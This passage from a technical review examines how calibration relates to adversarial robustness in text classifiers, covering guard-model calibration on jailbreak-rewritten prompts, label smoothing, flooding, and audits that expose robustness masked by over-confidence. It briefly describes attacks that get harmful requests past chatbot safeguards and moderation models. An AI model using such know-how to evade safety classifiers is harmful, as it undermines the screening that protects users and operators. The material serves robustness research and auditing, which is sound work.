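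These results make the correlation more credible, because ranking inputs by robustness would not have improved calibration if robustness were unrelated to over-confidence. They do not establish that fragility causes over-confidence, since an unusual or ambiguous image could both lie near the decision boundary and be misclassified with high confidence.

### The missing measurement on text

The finding that models are over-confident on easily attacked inputs is a correlation measured on images. No published study appears to have repeated the measurement on text, by sorting unaltered texts into groups according to how easily an attack changes their label and comparing calibration across the groups.

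The measurement is difficult partly because robustness is harder to score for text than for images. Pixels can change by any amount, so images can be ranked on a fine scale. A text attack might be scored by the number of words it replaces, but many short reviews would tie at two or three. If the attack tries only some of the possible substitutions, a success gives only an upper limit on the smallest number needed, and a failure gives no number.

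A more serious problem is that an attack such as TextFooler may fail only because the classifier is almost certain of its answer. Raina and colleagues found that calibration removes most of this apparent robustness. A ranking based on such an attack could count the texts on which the classifier is most over-confident as robust, and so reverse the pattern found on images. Researchers would need a measure of robustness that doesn't depend on confidence. For example, they could try every permitted one-word substitution and record whether any flips the label.

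### Calibration on attacked text

A high ECE after an attack may only mean that the attack caused many errors. The attack by Jin and colleagues reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews to 11.5%. With two labels, confidence never falls below 50%, so BERT's ECE on the attacked reviews was at least 38.5%, even if the model was as unsure as possible about each review.

In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the calibration of six guard models. Guard models are language models that screen the messages sent to a chatbot (prompts) and the chatbot's replies, labeling each one safe or unsafe. Their confidence comes from a softmax over the scores of the two labels. Liu and colleagues tested them on ordinary prompts from seven datasets and on prompts that attackers had rewritten to get harmful requests past a chatbot's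 safeguards.

Mean ECE across the six models was 21.1% on the seven ordinary datasets and 50.8% on the attacked prompts. The attack may not explain the whole gap, because most of the ordinary datasets mix safe and unsafe prompts, while attackers start from harmful requests. One ordinary dataset offers a closer comparison. It consists entirely of plainly worded harmful requests from HarmBench, the same benchmark the attacked prompts come from, although these requests are not the originals of the attacked prompts.

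| Guard model | Seven ordinary datasets | Plain harmful requests | Attacked prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 28.5 | 68.1 | 69.3 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 22.9 | 30.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 16.1 | 8.8 | 46.2 |
| Aegis-Guard-D | 22.7 | 50.5 | 40.4 |
| Aegis-Guard-P | 22.0 | 59.4 | 54.4 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 6.3 | 34.9 |

Three of the models were much worse calibrated on attacked prompts than on plain harmful requests. The two Aegis models were somewhat better calibrated on the attacked prompts. Llama-Guard was about equally bad on both, and was clearly badly calibrated even without the attack, with an ECE of 68.1% on the plain requests. ECE averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. With two labels, that gap is at most 50 points for a right answer and 100 for a wrong one, so Llama-Guard must have missed more than a third of the plain requests.

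Poor calibration under attack can also come from under-confidence, as it does with WildGuard. Its F1 score on the attacked prompts, which combines the share of harmful prompts it catches with the share of its alarms that are justified, was 92.8%. A model with that score is wrong on at most 13.4% of the prompts, and over-confidence cannot add more to the ECE than the share of wrong answers. At least 21 of the ECE's 34.9 points must therefore come from answers that were right more often than their confidence indicated. A confidence gate would send many of those prompts to a person unnecessarily.

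Liu and colleagues also tested nine guard models on judging chatbot replies, with the prompt given only as context. Almost the same replies appeared once with the plain request and once with the attacked version, so the comparison is nearly exact. Mean ECE was 19.8% with the plain requests and 20.3% with the attacked ones, rising for four models and falling for five. The attacks therefore had no consistent effect on calibration in this task.

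Recalibrating on ordinary text helped much less on attacked text. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each model on a dataset of 450 safe and unsafe prompts. This cut Llama-Guard's ECE from 20.5% to 9.4% on that dataset, but only from 69.3% to 65.6% on attacked prompts. Across the six models, mean ECE on attacked prompts fell from 50.8% to 49.1%. Another method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability for an empty input. It lowered the mean to 43.9%, although it made calibration considerably worse for one of the Aegis models. It can also change the predicted label, so the improvement may come partly from fewer errors.

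*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examines language models that state their confidence in writing instead of returning a softmax probability. Attacks raised the ECE of a GPT-4 model in most of the cases tested. Attacks on text thus often worsen calibration, but the effect depends on the model and on whether the attack changes the text the model has to classify.

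### Does training for calibration make a model robust?

Better calibration alone cannot remove adversarial examples, but training for calibration could still change the classifier in other ways that make it more robust. Qin and colleagues did not test this. Their adaptive smoothing method used information about robustness to improve calibration, and they measured calibration, accuracy and stability, but not resistance to attack.

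Studies that instead start from a defence and measure calibration have mixed results. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) found that an ordinary network was over-confident on attacked CIFAR-10 images and a robust one much less so. Qin and colleagues tested a form of adversarial training that teaches the network to be less confident on attacked images. On clean images, the resulting network's ECE was about the same as the ordinary network's on CIFAR-10 (2.37% against 2.49%) but higher on CIFAR-100 (7.95% against 6.11%). Robust networks can also be under-confident. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024), an attack designed to raise confidence made only a few of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and half of the ImageNet ones over-confident.

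*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) provides a small example from text. It defends BERT by adding randomness to its internal representations, which disrupts attacks that rely on the model's scores. With the defence, calibration improved on news topics, where the ECE fell from 3.9% to 2.3%, but worsened on film reviews, where it rose from 6.3% to 6.9%.

Hu and colleagues tested most directly whether calibration training helps against attacks. They compared versions 8 and 10 of decider-2b, an open decision model. Version 10 is version 8 plus 384 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. This training took calibration into account and used live web-browsing tasks, with no attacked inputs.

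Both versions received the same altered inputs. On the 4,380 eligible for both, the attack success rate stayed at 45.7%, a difference of 0.0 percentage points (95% interval −0.5 to 0.6). Hu and colleagues grouped their attacks into four families, and no family's success rate changed by more than 0.4 points.

The interval is so narrow that a benefit of even one point is unlikely for these two models and these inputs. But it reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of test scenarios. Repeating the same training stage could produce a model that behaves differently, and we can't estimate that variation from a single pair of models.

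The paper also reports no calibration measurements for either version, so it is unclear how much the extra stage improved calibration. The two versions had similar accuracy on clean inputs (80.2% and 79.5%), and under attack, similar shares of the answers still above a confidence of 0.8 were wrong (29.4% and 29.3%). If the extra stage barely changed the model's probabilities, the result is weak evidence about what a large improvement in calibration would do.

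The choice of attacks also limits the test. Hu and colleagues found the altered inputs by attacking Jev, then ran both versions of decider-2b on those same inputs. Two closely related models are likely to fail on many of the same inputs, and attacking each version separately could reveal differences that don't show up on these inputs.

They also compared two versions of another model, StartLux 4B. The attack success rate was 2.6 points higher for the later version (interval 1.1 to 4.0), and the whole increase came from attacks that insert instructions. But the later version adds both written reasoning and reinforcement learning, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. A stronger test would train several pairs of models that differ only in calibration training, report each model's ECE, and search for attacks on each model separately.

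## Training experiments: label smoothing and text attacks

Yang and colleagues presented a test of this kind for label smoothing at the ACL conference in July 2023. They trained pairs of text classifiers that differed only in smoothing and searched for attacks on each one separately, but did not report any model's ECE. They concluded that smoothing makes text classifiers harder to attack and reduces over-confident errors. Attack success fell on most tasks, but the change was negligible on some. Confidence in wrong answers also fell, mostly because smoothing lowers confidence in all answers.

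### Results for BERT and DistilBERT

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, for three passes over the training data, once with hard targets and once with smoothed targets ($\alpha = 0.45$). The tasks included classifying short film reviews (MR and SST-2) and longer Yelp reviews as positive or negative, and sorting AG News articles into four topics. In another task, SNLI, the classifier decides whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

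The evaluation used 1,000 random test examples per task, except for SST-2, which has only 872. The attacks on each model were TextFooler, BAE and the white-box SemAttack. The results are averages over three training runs, with a standard deviation below 2%.

The table gives some of the strongest and weakest results for BERT, in percent. Adversarial accuracy is calculated from the published figures as clean accuracy times the share of attacks that failed.

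| Task and attack | Success, hard targets | Success, smoothed | Adversarial accuracy, hard targets | Adversarial accuracy, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, SemAttack | 93.55 | 36.17 | 6.3 | 62.4 |
| AG News, SemAttack | 52.65 | 30.49 | 44.9 | 65.8 |
| AG News, TextFooler | 88.26 | 77.47 | 11.1 | 21.3 |
| SST-2, TextFooler | 96.38 | 88.92 | 3.3 | 10.2 |
| SST-2, BAE | 57.11 | 53.42 | 39.4 | 42.9 |
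| SNLI, TextFooler | 96.50 | 96.15 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| SNLI, BAE | 74.95 | 74.82 | 22.4 | 22.5 |

Smoothing changed BERT's accuracy on unattacked text by less than half a point on these tasks. On AG News, it nearly doubled accuracy under TextFooler, although the attack still flipped more than three quarters of the correct answers. On SNLI, the drop in TextFooler's success rate amounts to about three texts in a sample of 1,000, which is well within the variation between training runs.

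Label smoothing improved robustness most against SemAttack. It may have made the models less sensitive to word changes, but the same pattern would appear if it had only distorted the gradients that SemAttack uses.

Yang and colleagues write that smoothed models are more robust against every attack on every dataset. That holds for BERT in their main comparison, but the appendix contains exceptions. With smoothing, TextFooler's success rate against DistilBERT on MR rose from 94.9% to 95.9%, and BAE's success rate against ALBERT, another variant of BERT, rose from 60.2% to 65.0% on SST-2. One of the better results also came from ALBERT. TextFooler's success rate against it on AG News fell from 77.7% to 56.7%.

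The effect of label smoothing varies by task, and nobody has explained why. MR and SST-2 both contain short film reviews with two labels, yet smoothing lowered TextFooler's success rate against BERT by 7.5 points on SST-2 and by only 0.5 on MR. SST-2 has about eight times as many training examples as MR, which might account for the difference. But SNLI has about eight times as many as SST-2, and smoothing barely helped there against TextFooler or BAE.

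### More smoothing does not always bring more robustness

Yang and colleagues varied $\alpha$ on AG News and SST-2. Attack success tended to fall as $\alpha$ rose, but values above 0.45 brought no further improvement. They also tried adversarial label smoothing, which at $\alpha = 0.45$ trains the model towards a top probability of 0.55.

These variants allow a direct comparison of confidence and robustness. The table shows TextFooler's success rate against BERT and BERT's average confidence on the successful examples, both in percent.

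| Training | AG News, success | AG News, confidence | SNLI, success | SNLI, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | 88.3 | 59.0 | 96.5 | 68.3 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.1 | 78.4 | 55.2 | 96.7 | 65.0 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.45 | 77.5 | 42.5 | 96.2 | 52.6 |
| Adversarial smoothing, α = 0.45 | 77.7 | 32.9 | 96.5 | 41.2 |

On AG News, light smoothing achieved about nine tenths of the gain in robustness while lowering confidence by four points. The stronger variants lowered confidence by another 13 to 22 points, but the attack succeeded about as often as it did with light smoothing. On SNLI, confidence fell by up to 27 points and robustness did not change. If lower confidence protected these models, the attacks should have succeeded less often as confidence fell further.

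The SST-2 results fit the idea better. TextFooler's success rate fell from 96.4% to 94.4% at $\alpha = 0.1$ and to 88.9% at $\alpha = 0.45$, while confidence on the successful examples fell from 78.4% to 74.4% and then to 63.6%. Even so, there is little reason to set $\alpha$ as high as 0.45 for a classifier like the AG News one, since a lower value gives nearly the same protection with less under-confidence.

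### Transfer to other datasets

A deployed classifier often receives text unlike its training data. To test whether label smoothing still helps in that case, Yang and colleagues trained models on one dataset and attacked them on another with the same labels. Smoothing usually helped less than when both datasets were the same. For example, when a BERT model trained with smoothing on SST-2 was attacked on Yelp reviews, SemAttack succeeded on 68.2% of the reviews the model had classified correctly, compared with 36.2% when the model was trained on Yelp. Without smoothing, the rates were 95.8% and 93.6%.

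Label smoothing gave a model trained on SST-2 almost no protection against TextFooler on Yelp, where the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time, compared with 99.6% against the ordinary model. For a BERT trained on MR and attacked on SST-2, the success rate was 90.9% with or without smoothing.

Label smoothing improved robustness to TextFooler by about two points in models trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI, a similar task with more varied sentences. SemAttack still flipped 98.8% of the smoothed BERT's correct answers. Smoothing also lowered DistilBERT's accuracy on clean MNLI text from 65.4% to 62.1%.

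### The quality of the altered texts

An attack can succeed just as often and still become harder if it has to damage the text more. Yang and colleagues used software to score the successful examples for fluency, similarity to the original and grammatical errors. On SST-2, the perplexity of TextFooler's examples was 400 against the ordinary BERT and 448 against the one trained with label smoothing. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, here GPT-2, predicts a text, so a higher value suggests less natural writing. Similarity to the original fell from 0.800 to 0.779 with label smoothing.

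With BAE, the differences were smaller. Perplexity rose from 301 to 305, and similarity fell from 0.867 to 0.855. The scores come from different sets of texts, because different attacks succeeded against each model. No human readers judged the texts.

One of the paper's examples shows why it would help to have people check the altered texts. BAE changed the review "at once half-baked and overheated" to "at once warm and overheated". This fooled the ordinary BERT, while the attack found no change that fooled the one trained with label smoothing. But "half-baked" is a criticism and "warm" is often praise, so the review's correct label may have changed too.

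### Are the errors less over-confident?

On SST-2, BERT's average confidence on successful TextFooler examples fell from 78.43% to 63.62% with label smoothing. Yang and colleagues take such falls as evidence that smoothing reduces over-confident errors, which is true in absolute terms. But smoothing with $\alpha = 0.45$ trains a two-label model towards 77.5% confidence in the correct label, while hard targets train it towards 100%. The fall might therefore show only that the model is less confident in all its predictions.

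One way to separate the two effects is to place each average on a scale from chance to the training target:

$$s = \frac{c - 1/K}{q_{\text{true}} - 1/K}$$

Here $c$ is the average confidence on successful adversarial examples, $K$ is the number of labels, and $q_{\text{true}}$ is the target for the correct label. A value of 0 means that the wrong answers are at chance level, and 1 means that they are as confident as the targets for correct answers. The calculation uses the published averages, but it is not part of Yang and colleagues' analysis. These are the results for BERT under TextFooler:

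| Task | Smoothed target | Confidence, hard targets | Confidence, smoothed | Rescaled, hard targets | Rescaled, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 77.5% | 78.4% | 63.6% | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Yelp | 77.5% | 64.9% | 55.4% | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| AG News | 66.25% | 59.0% | 42.5% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| SNLI | 70% | 68.3% | 52.6% | 0.52 | 0.53 |

On SST-2, if wrong answers had kept the same relative position on the confidence scale, their confidence would have fallen to 65.6%. The lower target therefore accounts for 12.8 points of the 14.8-point fall. It accounts for at least 70% of the fall for all three attacks on these four datasets. It explains the whole fall on SNLI and leaves the most unexplained on Yelp, where smoothing may have had a further effect.

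The rescaling assumes that confidence on clean text is close to the training target. Yang and colleagues do not publish average clean confidences, so nobody can check this assumption directly from their figures. The closest check is a fourth attack in the appendix, which uses gradients to find a promising distribution of word changes and then samples altered texts from it. This attack tends to push a text far past the decision boundary instead of stopping soon after the label changes.

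On SST-2, its successful examples had an average confidence of 98.75% with hard targets and 76.35% with smoothing. The figures were 99.24% and 76.52% on Yelp, and 95.35% and 63.25% on AG News. Although these texts were altered, they show that both kinds of model can reach confidences close to their targets. On SNLI, however, confidence was 59.99% with hard targets and 37.28% with smoothing. The rescaled measure also fell, from 0.40 to 0.11, so the lower target explains only part of the drop in confidence.

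Label smoothing reduced the same attack's success rate on SST-2 from 98.4% to 82.9%. When the attack succeeded, however, the smoothed model's confidence in the wrong answer averaged 76.35%, almost as high as the confidence it was trained to have in the right one. If an operator lowered the threshold of a confidence gate to 0.75 to suit the smoothed model, an error with that average confidence would pass.

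Adversarial label smoothing lowered confidence by more than its target implies. Under TextFooler, rescaled confidence fell from 0.45 to 0.26 on AG News and from 0.52 to 0.36 on SNLI. Part of this may come from the scale. TextFooler stops once a wrong label becomes more probable than the correct one, and with three or four labels, the confidence at that point depends on the probability of the remaining labels. Chance is therefore only a rough lower end for the scale when there are more than two labels.

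Raising the temperature could lower confidence as much as smoothing did on SST-2, without any retraining. If we assume the ordinary model is 98% confident on a clean review, a temperature of about 3.1 would reduce that to 77.5%. It would also reduce the confidence of a wrong answer from 78.43% to about 60%, slightly below the 63.62% that smoothing produced. Lower confidence in errors is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at recognising them.

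The different confidence scales also affect another comparison in the appendix. Yang and colleagues grouped clean texts by confidence and found that, among high-confidence texts, attacks on smoothed models usually had to change a larger share of the words. On Yelp, BAE also succeeded less often against smoothed models in these groups. But a review with a confidence of 0.76 is among the most certain for a smoothed model and among the least certain for an ordinary one, so it would be fairer to compare texts by their rank within each model.

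### Flooding

Unlike label smoothing, flooding keeps the hard targets and stops the training loss from approaching zero. If $J$ is the average loss on a batch of examples, training minimizes

$$\tilde{J} = |J - b| + b,$$

where $b$ is the flood level. Above $b$, the model learns as usual. Below $b$, the sign of the gradient reverses and the next step raises the loss. An average loss of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 0.90 for the correct label if all examples are alike. Since flooding controls only the average, the model can be nearly certain about some examples if it is less certain about others.

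Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Flooding-X*, used this method to defend BERT. Their explanation starts with one step that lowers the loss and one that raises it. With a learning rate of $\varepsilon$, the two steps nearly cancel and leave

$$\theta_{n+1} \approx \theta_{n-1} - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\nabla_\theta \lVert g(\theta_{n-1})\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $g$ for the gradient of the loss. The remaining movement makes the gradient smaller, so the model drifts towards a region where the loss is flat.

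The explanation's weak point is that the loss becomes flat with respect to the parameters, whereas an attacker changes the text. As further evidence for the explanation, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the word embeddings and found that the loss changed least in the flooded model, but a random change is much easier to withstand than one chosen by an attacker.

The flood level $b$ is difficult to set. If it is too high, the model does not learn the task, and if it is too low, flooding has no effect. Flooding-X narrows the choice by comparing gradient directions across batches of examples to check whether a training step that helps one batch also helps the others. Liu and colleagues treat a change of sign in this measure as the start of overfitting and look for $b$ near the training loss at that point.

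The reported gains from flooding were large, even though training used no attacked texts. On SST-2, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 10.8% to 34.9%, while clean accuracy rose slightly, from 92.7% to 93.1%. On AG News, accuracy under attack rose from 20.5% to 42.4%. The best of four adversarial training methods reached only 19.6% on SST-2 and 39.7% on AG News. Flooding also added little training time. One pass through the SST-2 training data took 272 seconds, compared with 260 for ordinary fine-tuning and 1,305 for a standard form of adversarial training.

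Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, independently tried to reproduce the Flooding-X result and failed. They trained BERT on SST-2 with flood levels based on the Flooding-X paper and attacked it with TextFooler. Accuracy under attack was 7.0% without flooding and 4.9%, 7.5% and 4.1% at flood levels of 0.0125, 0.025 and 0.05, respectively. They concluded that flooding alone does not improve robustness.

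Zhu and Rao ran each configuration once and tried only three levels, so they may have missed a narrow range that works. Liu and colleagues found that small changes in $b$ could have a large effect. Their search in steps of 0.01 reached only 26.4% on SST-2, compared with 34.9% from their selection method, although both methods adjust only $b$. Either the result depends on a very precise value of $b$ or it varies a lot between runs. In both cases, an engineer could not rely on flooding without testing the finished model against attacks. The Flooding-X paper also does not measure confidence on attacked texts, so it cannot show whether any gain came from reducing over-confidence.

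### Correcting over-confidence during adversarial training

Zhu and Rao were mainly interested in combining flooding with adversarial training. Adversarial training for text usually means making small harmful changes to the numbers that represent the words and training the model to answer correctly anyway. They found that BERT memorizes these altered training examples. Its loss on them falls almost to zero within a few passes, while its loss on altered test examples keeps rising. They call this robust overfitting.

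They first tried two standard remedies. Weight decay, which keeps the parameters small, did not stop the rise in test loss. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, stopped it only at very high rates, where accuracy under attack was poor. Flooding with $b = 0.1$ kept the test loss low and improved accuracy against the same kind of numerical change.

The lower loss does not prove that the model makes fewer mistakes. A wrong answer that leaves the correct label with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the loss, while one that leaves it with 0.20 adds only 1.6. A model can therefore reduce its loss by being less certain of the same errors. Accuracy under attack is the better test, and on real word substitutions flooding had mixed effects. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler in percent for three methods of adversarial training:

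| Model and task | Method | Without flooding | With flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | FreeLB | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| BERT, SST-2 | TAVAT | 14.6 | 11.2 |
| BERT, SST-2 | InfoBERT | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| DeBERTa, AG News | FreeLB | 26.0 | 26.6 |
| DeBERTa, AG News | TAVAT | 25.6 | 21.1 |
| DeBERTa, AG News | InfoBERT | 27.5 | 29.5 |

Flooding helped in four cases and hurt in two, and no change exceeded 4.5 points. These are again single runs, so the smaller changes may be chance. Adversarial training had a larger effect on AG News, where DeBERTa's accuracy under attack was only 12.6% without it. Zhu and Rao acknowledge that resistance to numerical changes in word representations does not reliably carry over to word substitutions. Curbing over-confidence during adversarial training therefore has at best a small and uncertain benefit against TextFooler.

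### Label smoothing in current language models

BERT, DistilBERT and DeBERTa were common choices for text classification when these studies appeared. Decision models are built differently, so researchers have to measure their resistance to attack directly. Recent work shows that label smoothing still improves calibration in larger language models, but it tests them only on clean inputs.

Much of this work concerns instruction tuning, which trains a language model on examples to follow requests. Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that instruction tuning tends to make models over-confident, and that a smoothing fraction of 0.1 during tuning counteracts this. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to two sets of multiple-choice questions, one in 42 languages and the other in 29. The table gives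 the ECE in percent, without and with smoothing, after tuning on one of the instruction datasets that both studies used.

| Model | English questions (MMLU) | 42 languages (GlobalMMLU) | 29 languages (MMLU-ProX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 9.6 → 2.8 | 6.6 → 4.6 | 12.9 → 10.7 |
| Llama 3 or 3.1, 8 billion | 5.0 → 1.2 | 7.3 → 3.8 | 16.3 → 14.8 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 34.1 → 2.0 | 18.5 → 4.3 | 10.0 → 5.9 |

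Smoothing lowered the ECE in every case, and accuracy never fell by more than about half a point. The benefit was smaller on MMLU-ProX, which has up to ten options per question, and the Llama model remained badly calibrated there. The 2026 study also found that tuning raised confidence in languages absent from the tuning data. In Yoruba, one such language, the models became more confident without becoming more accurate, and smoothing reduced the problem.

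BERT's classifier spreads the smoothing fraction $\alpha$ over two to four labels, but a language model spreads it over its entire vocabulary of words and word fragments, which has about 256,000 entries in Gemma. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the formula for the best logit gap gives about 14.7 for Gemma, compared with 1.24 for the two-label BERT at $\alpha = 0.45$. A model that reached a gap of 14.7 would still be almost certain when choosing among a few answer options. Light smoothing therefore doesn't give a language model the low confidence limit that explains most of BERT's fall in confidence. The language model's better calibration must come from the effects of smoothing during training.

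Wang and colleagues apply a penalty such as label smoothing only to training examples that cover what the model already knows, since these do the most to make it over-confident. Their method, CogCalib, first lets the model adapt to the task's format. It then treats an example as known if its loss is below a threshold, which it updates during training. For Llama3-8B, this reduced the ECE by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning while preserving accuracy.

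Qin and colleagues' adaptive method for images smooths labels most where a small change to the input flips the prediction. CogCalib may favor the opposite kind of example, because it smooths where the loss is already low. The correct answer has a high probability there, so the prediction is harder to flip unless the model is unusually sensitive around those examples. Both methods improve calibration on clean inputs, but neither paper tests whether its choice of examples makes a text classifier harder to attack.

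## Audits: whether the measured robustness is real

The training experiments measure every gain in robustness by counting failed attacks, but some attacks may have failed only because their search was disrupted. An auditor therefore tests the same classifier with a modified attack.

### Gradient masking in images and text

Many attacks on image classifiers follow the model's gradients to find adversarial examples. Gradient masking stops the gradients from leading to these examples, but the examples still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine image defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

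They also listed five signs of masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- Black-box attacks, which have less information, beat white-box attacks.
- An attack that may change the input without limit still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradients miss.
- A larger permitted change does not raise the success rate.

None of these five signs should appear when an attack works properly. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers came to treat the signs as a sufficient test for masking, although they don't cover every case and their absence doesn't rule it out.

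TextFooler guides its search with the probability of the correct label instead of a gradient. Suppose the logit gap on a review is 4 and deleting one word lowers it to 3.6. At a temperature of 1, the confidence drops from 0.982 to 0.973, which shows that the word matters. At a temperature of 0.2, the two gaps become 20 and 18. Single-precision arithmetic rounds the confidence to exactly 1 for any gap above about 17, so the attack detects no change.

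With two labels, temperature can disturb TextFooler only through rounding. The probability of the correct label always falls when the gap falls, so in exact arithmetic TextFooler would rank words and choose substitutes in the same order at every temperature.

### One classifier at three temperatures

Raina and colleagues mainly study a DeBERTa film-review classifier trained on the Rotten Tomatoes dataset. They attacked it at its ordinary temperature and at the two extreme temperatures. Besides TextFooler and BAE, they used PWWS, which also substitutes synonyms, and DeepWordBug, which alters characters within words. The table gives accuracy under attack in percent, averaged over three training runs.

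| Version | Average confidence | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.08 | 31.39 | 17.82 | 20.42 | 20.11 |
| Under-confident | 50.00007 | 31.21 | 20.98 | 25.17 | 32.18 |
| Over-confident | 99.98 | 37.71 | 54.35 | 59.29 | 65.60 |

Under TextFooler, the over-confident version looks three times as robust as the ordinary one, although the two misclassify exactly the same texts. To find the cause, Raina and colleagues compared how each attack ranked the words of each review in the two versions. The average rank correlation was 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The attacks on the over-confident version therefore often started with the wrong words.

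Extreme under-confidence disrupted the attack's search less. Single-precision arithmetic can represent about a dozen values between 50% and 50.00007%, so the attack still has a coarse signal to follow.

BERT and RoBERTa, another pre-trained model, gave similar results on the same reviews. Over-confidence raised accuracy under TextFooler from 21.01% to 45.84% for BERT and from 17.01% to 53.63% for RoBERTa. For DeBERTa on AG News, accuracy rose from 31.63% to 84.79%.

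On AG News, the under-confident version also gained a lot, reaching 59.17%. The paper doesn't explain this, but the number of labels, four, may be part of the reason. At a very high temperature, the probability of the correct label depends on how far its logit exceeds the average of all the logits, and hardly on its lead over the next-highest one. If the logits are (5, 4, 0, 0) and the first label is correct, a substitution that raises the second logit to 5 brings the classifier to the brink of an error, while one that raises the third and fourth logits to 1 achieves little. At a temperature of 1, the first substitution lowers the correct label's probability much more (from 0.72 to 0.50, against 0.71 for the second). At a very high temperature, the second lowers it more, so the attack chooses the wrong substitution.

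This can't be the whole explanation, because extreme under-confidence raised accuracy only from 5.77% to 6.78% on Twitter messages with six emotion labels. That classifier may be so easy to attack that even a poorly guided search succeeds.

### Over-confidence by accident

Training can accidentally have the same effect as setting such temperatures. Raina and colleagues noticed this with DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training that attacks each training example several times and combines the resulting gradients. Their DDi-AT model had an average confidence of 99.97% and an accuracy of 56.54% under TextFooler.

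They traced the over-confidence to gradient normalization, which rescales the gradient to the same length at every update. Without it, the average confidence of DDi-AT was 96.98%. Adding it to ordinary training, with no attacked examples, raised the average confidence from 97.08% to 99.96%. Gradient clipping, which only shortens gradients that are too long, did not have this effect. A plausible reason is that normalization keeps gradients at full length after the model fits its training examples, when they would normally shrink, and so keeps pushing the confidence up.

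A developer who compared settings of DDi-AT without recalibrating would have picked the wrong one. Accuracy under PWWS was 61.07% when the attack used for training had three steps and 40.06% when it had seven. After recalibration, accuracy was 23.08% with three steps and 31.21% with seven.

### Recalibrating before the attack

Raina and colleagues propose two ways for an attacker or auditor to get around extreme confidence. Both methods attack a copy of the classifier with a different temperature, then test the resulting texts on the original. Since changing the temperature doesn't change the predicted label, the original misclassifies any text that the copy misclassifies.

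The first way is ordinary temperature scaling on clean, labeled validation texts. This requires logits or unrounded probabilities. Probabilities are enough because their logarithms differ from the logits only by a constant shared by all labels. If a service rounds its probabilities to 1.00, this information is lost.

The second way is to search for the temperature at which the attack succeeds most often. The program attacks the validation texts with DeepWordBug, raises the temperature tenfold and attacks again to see which direction helps, then narrows the range step by step. Each step requires a whole round of attacks, whereas calibration only needs predictions on ordinary texts. The search is therefore slow, and a service might notice the many similar queries.

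The table shows DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes, in percent. The paper reports no temperature search for the last two models.

| Model | No correction | After calibration | After temperature search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-confident through temperature | 54.35 | 17.82 | 17.82 |
| Under-confident through temperature | 20.98 | 21.89 | 17.82 |
| DDi-AT | 56.54 | 18.36 | 18.88 |
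| Ordinary training with normalization | 47.22 | 18.79 | – |
| PGD adversarial training with normalization | 58.02 | 17.73 | – |

The ordinary classifier scored 17.82%, so nearly all the apparent gain disappears. Calibration changed the TextFooler scores of models trained without normalization by only a few hundredths of a point, which suggests that it doesn't simply lower every model's score. The paper also reports a fall from 54.32% to 15.13% for ASCC, an adversarial training method based on synonyms. But the calibrated figures for ASCC with and without normalization are identical, including the standard deviations, so this may not be a separate result.

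Calibration did not work for the under-confident version. Raina and colleagues attribute this to fitting the temperature by gradient descent. An over-confident model needs a temperature above 1, while an under-confident one needs a temperature between 0 and 1, which is a smaller range for gradient descent to find.

The published figures suggest that the temperature fit failed badly. A confidence of 50.00007% corresponds to a logit gap of about 0.000003, so the temperature would have to fall to around a millionth. The loss hardly depends on the temperature near 1, so plain gradient descent with the paper's learning rate of 0.01 and limit of 5,000 steps would move the temperature by less than 0.0001. The average confidence after "calibration" was 50.00004%. The weakness is therefore in the fitting procedure, and an auditor who tried temperatures of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on could calibrate the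 under-confident version just as well.

Other forms of recalibration are less suitable. Platt scaling, for example, has more adjustable parameters than a single temperature and can change the order of the logits, so a text that fools the recalibrated copy may not fool the original. It raised the under-confident version's accuracy under TextFooler to 70.33%, which made the illusion of robustness much worse.

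### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues also found a robustness gain that remained after recalibration. They divided the logits by a large temperature during training, so the model had to produce much larger logit gaps to reach the same loss. Raising the training temperature from 1 to 200 and adding gradient normalization increased accuracy under TextFooler after calibration from 18.79% to 26.83%. Accuracy also rose from 32.40% to 35.83% under BAE, from 21.36% to 31.49% under PWWS and from 21.11% to 35.18% under DeepWordBug. Clean accuracy fell from 88.56% to 87.55%.

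Without calibration, the same model scored 56.62% under TextFooler. More than three quarters of its apparent gain over the ordinary model was therefore not real. The rest is uncertain, because the standard deviation over the three training runs was 4.57 points.

The benefit depends on the dataset. The table shows which of the training temperatures tried gave the best result under TextFooler for each dataset. The task in CoLA is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, in QNLI whether a sentence answers a question, and in MRPC whether two sentences mean the same thing.

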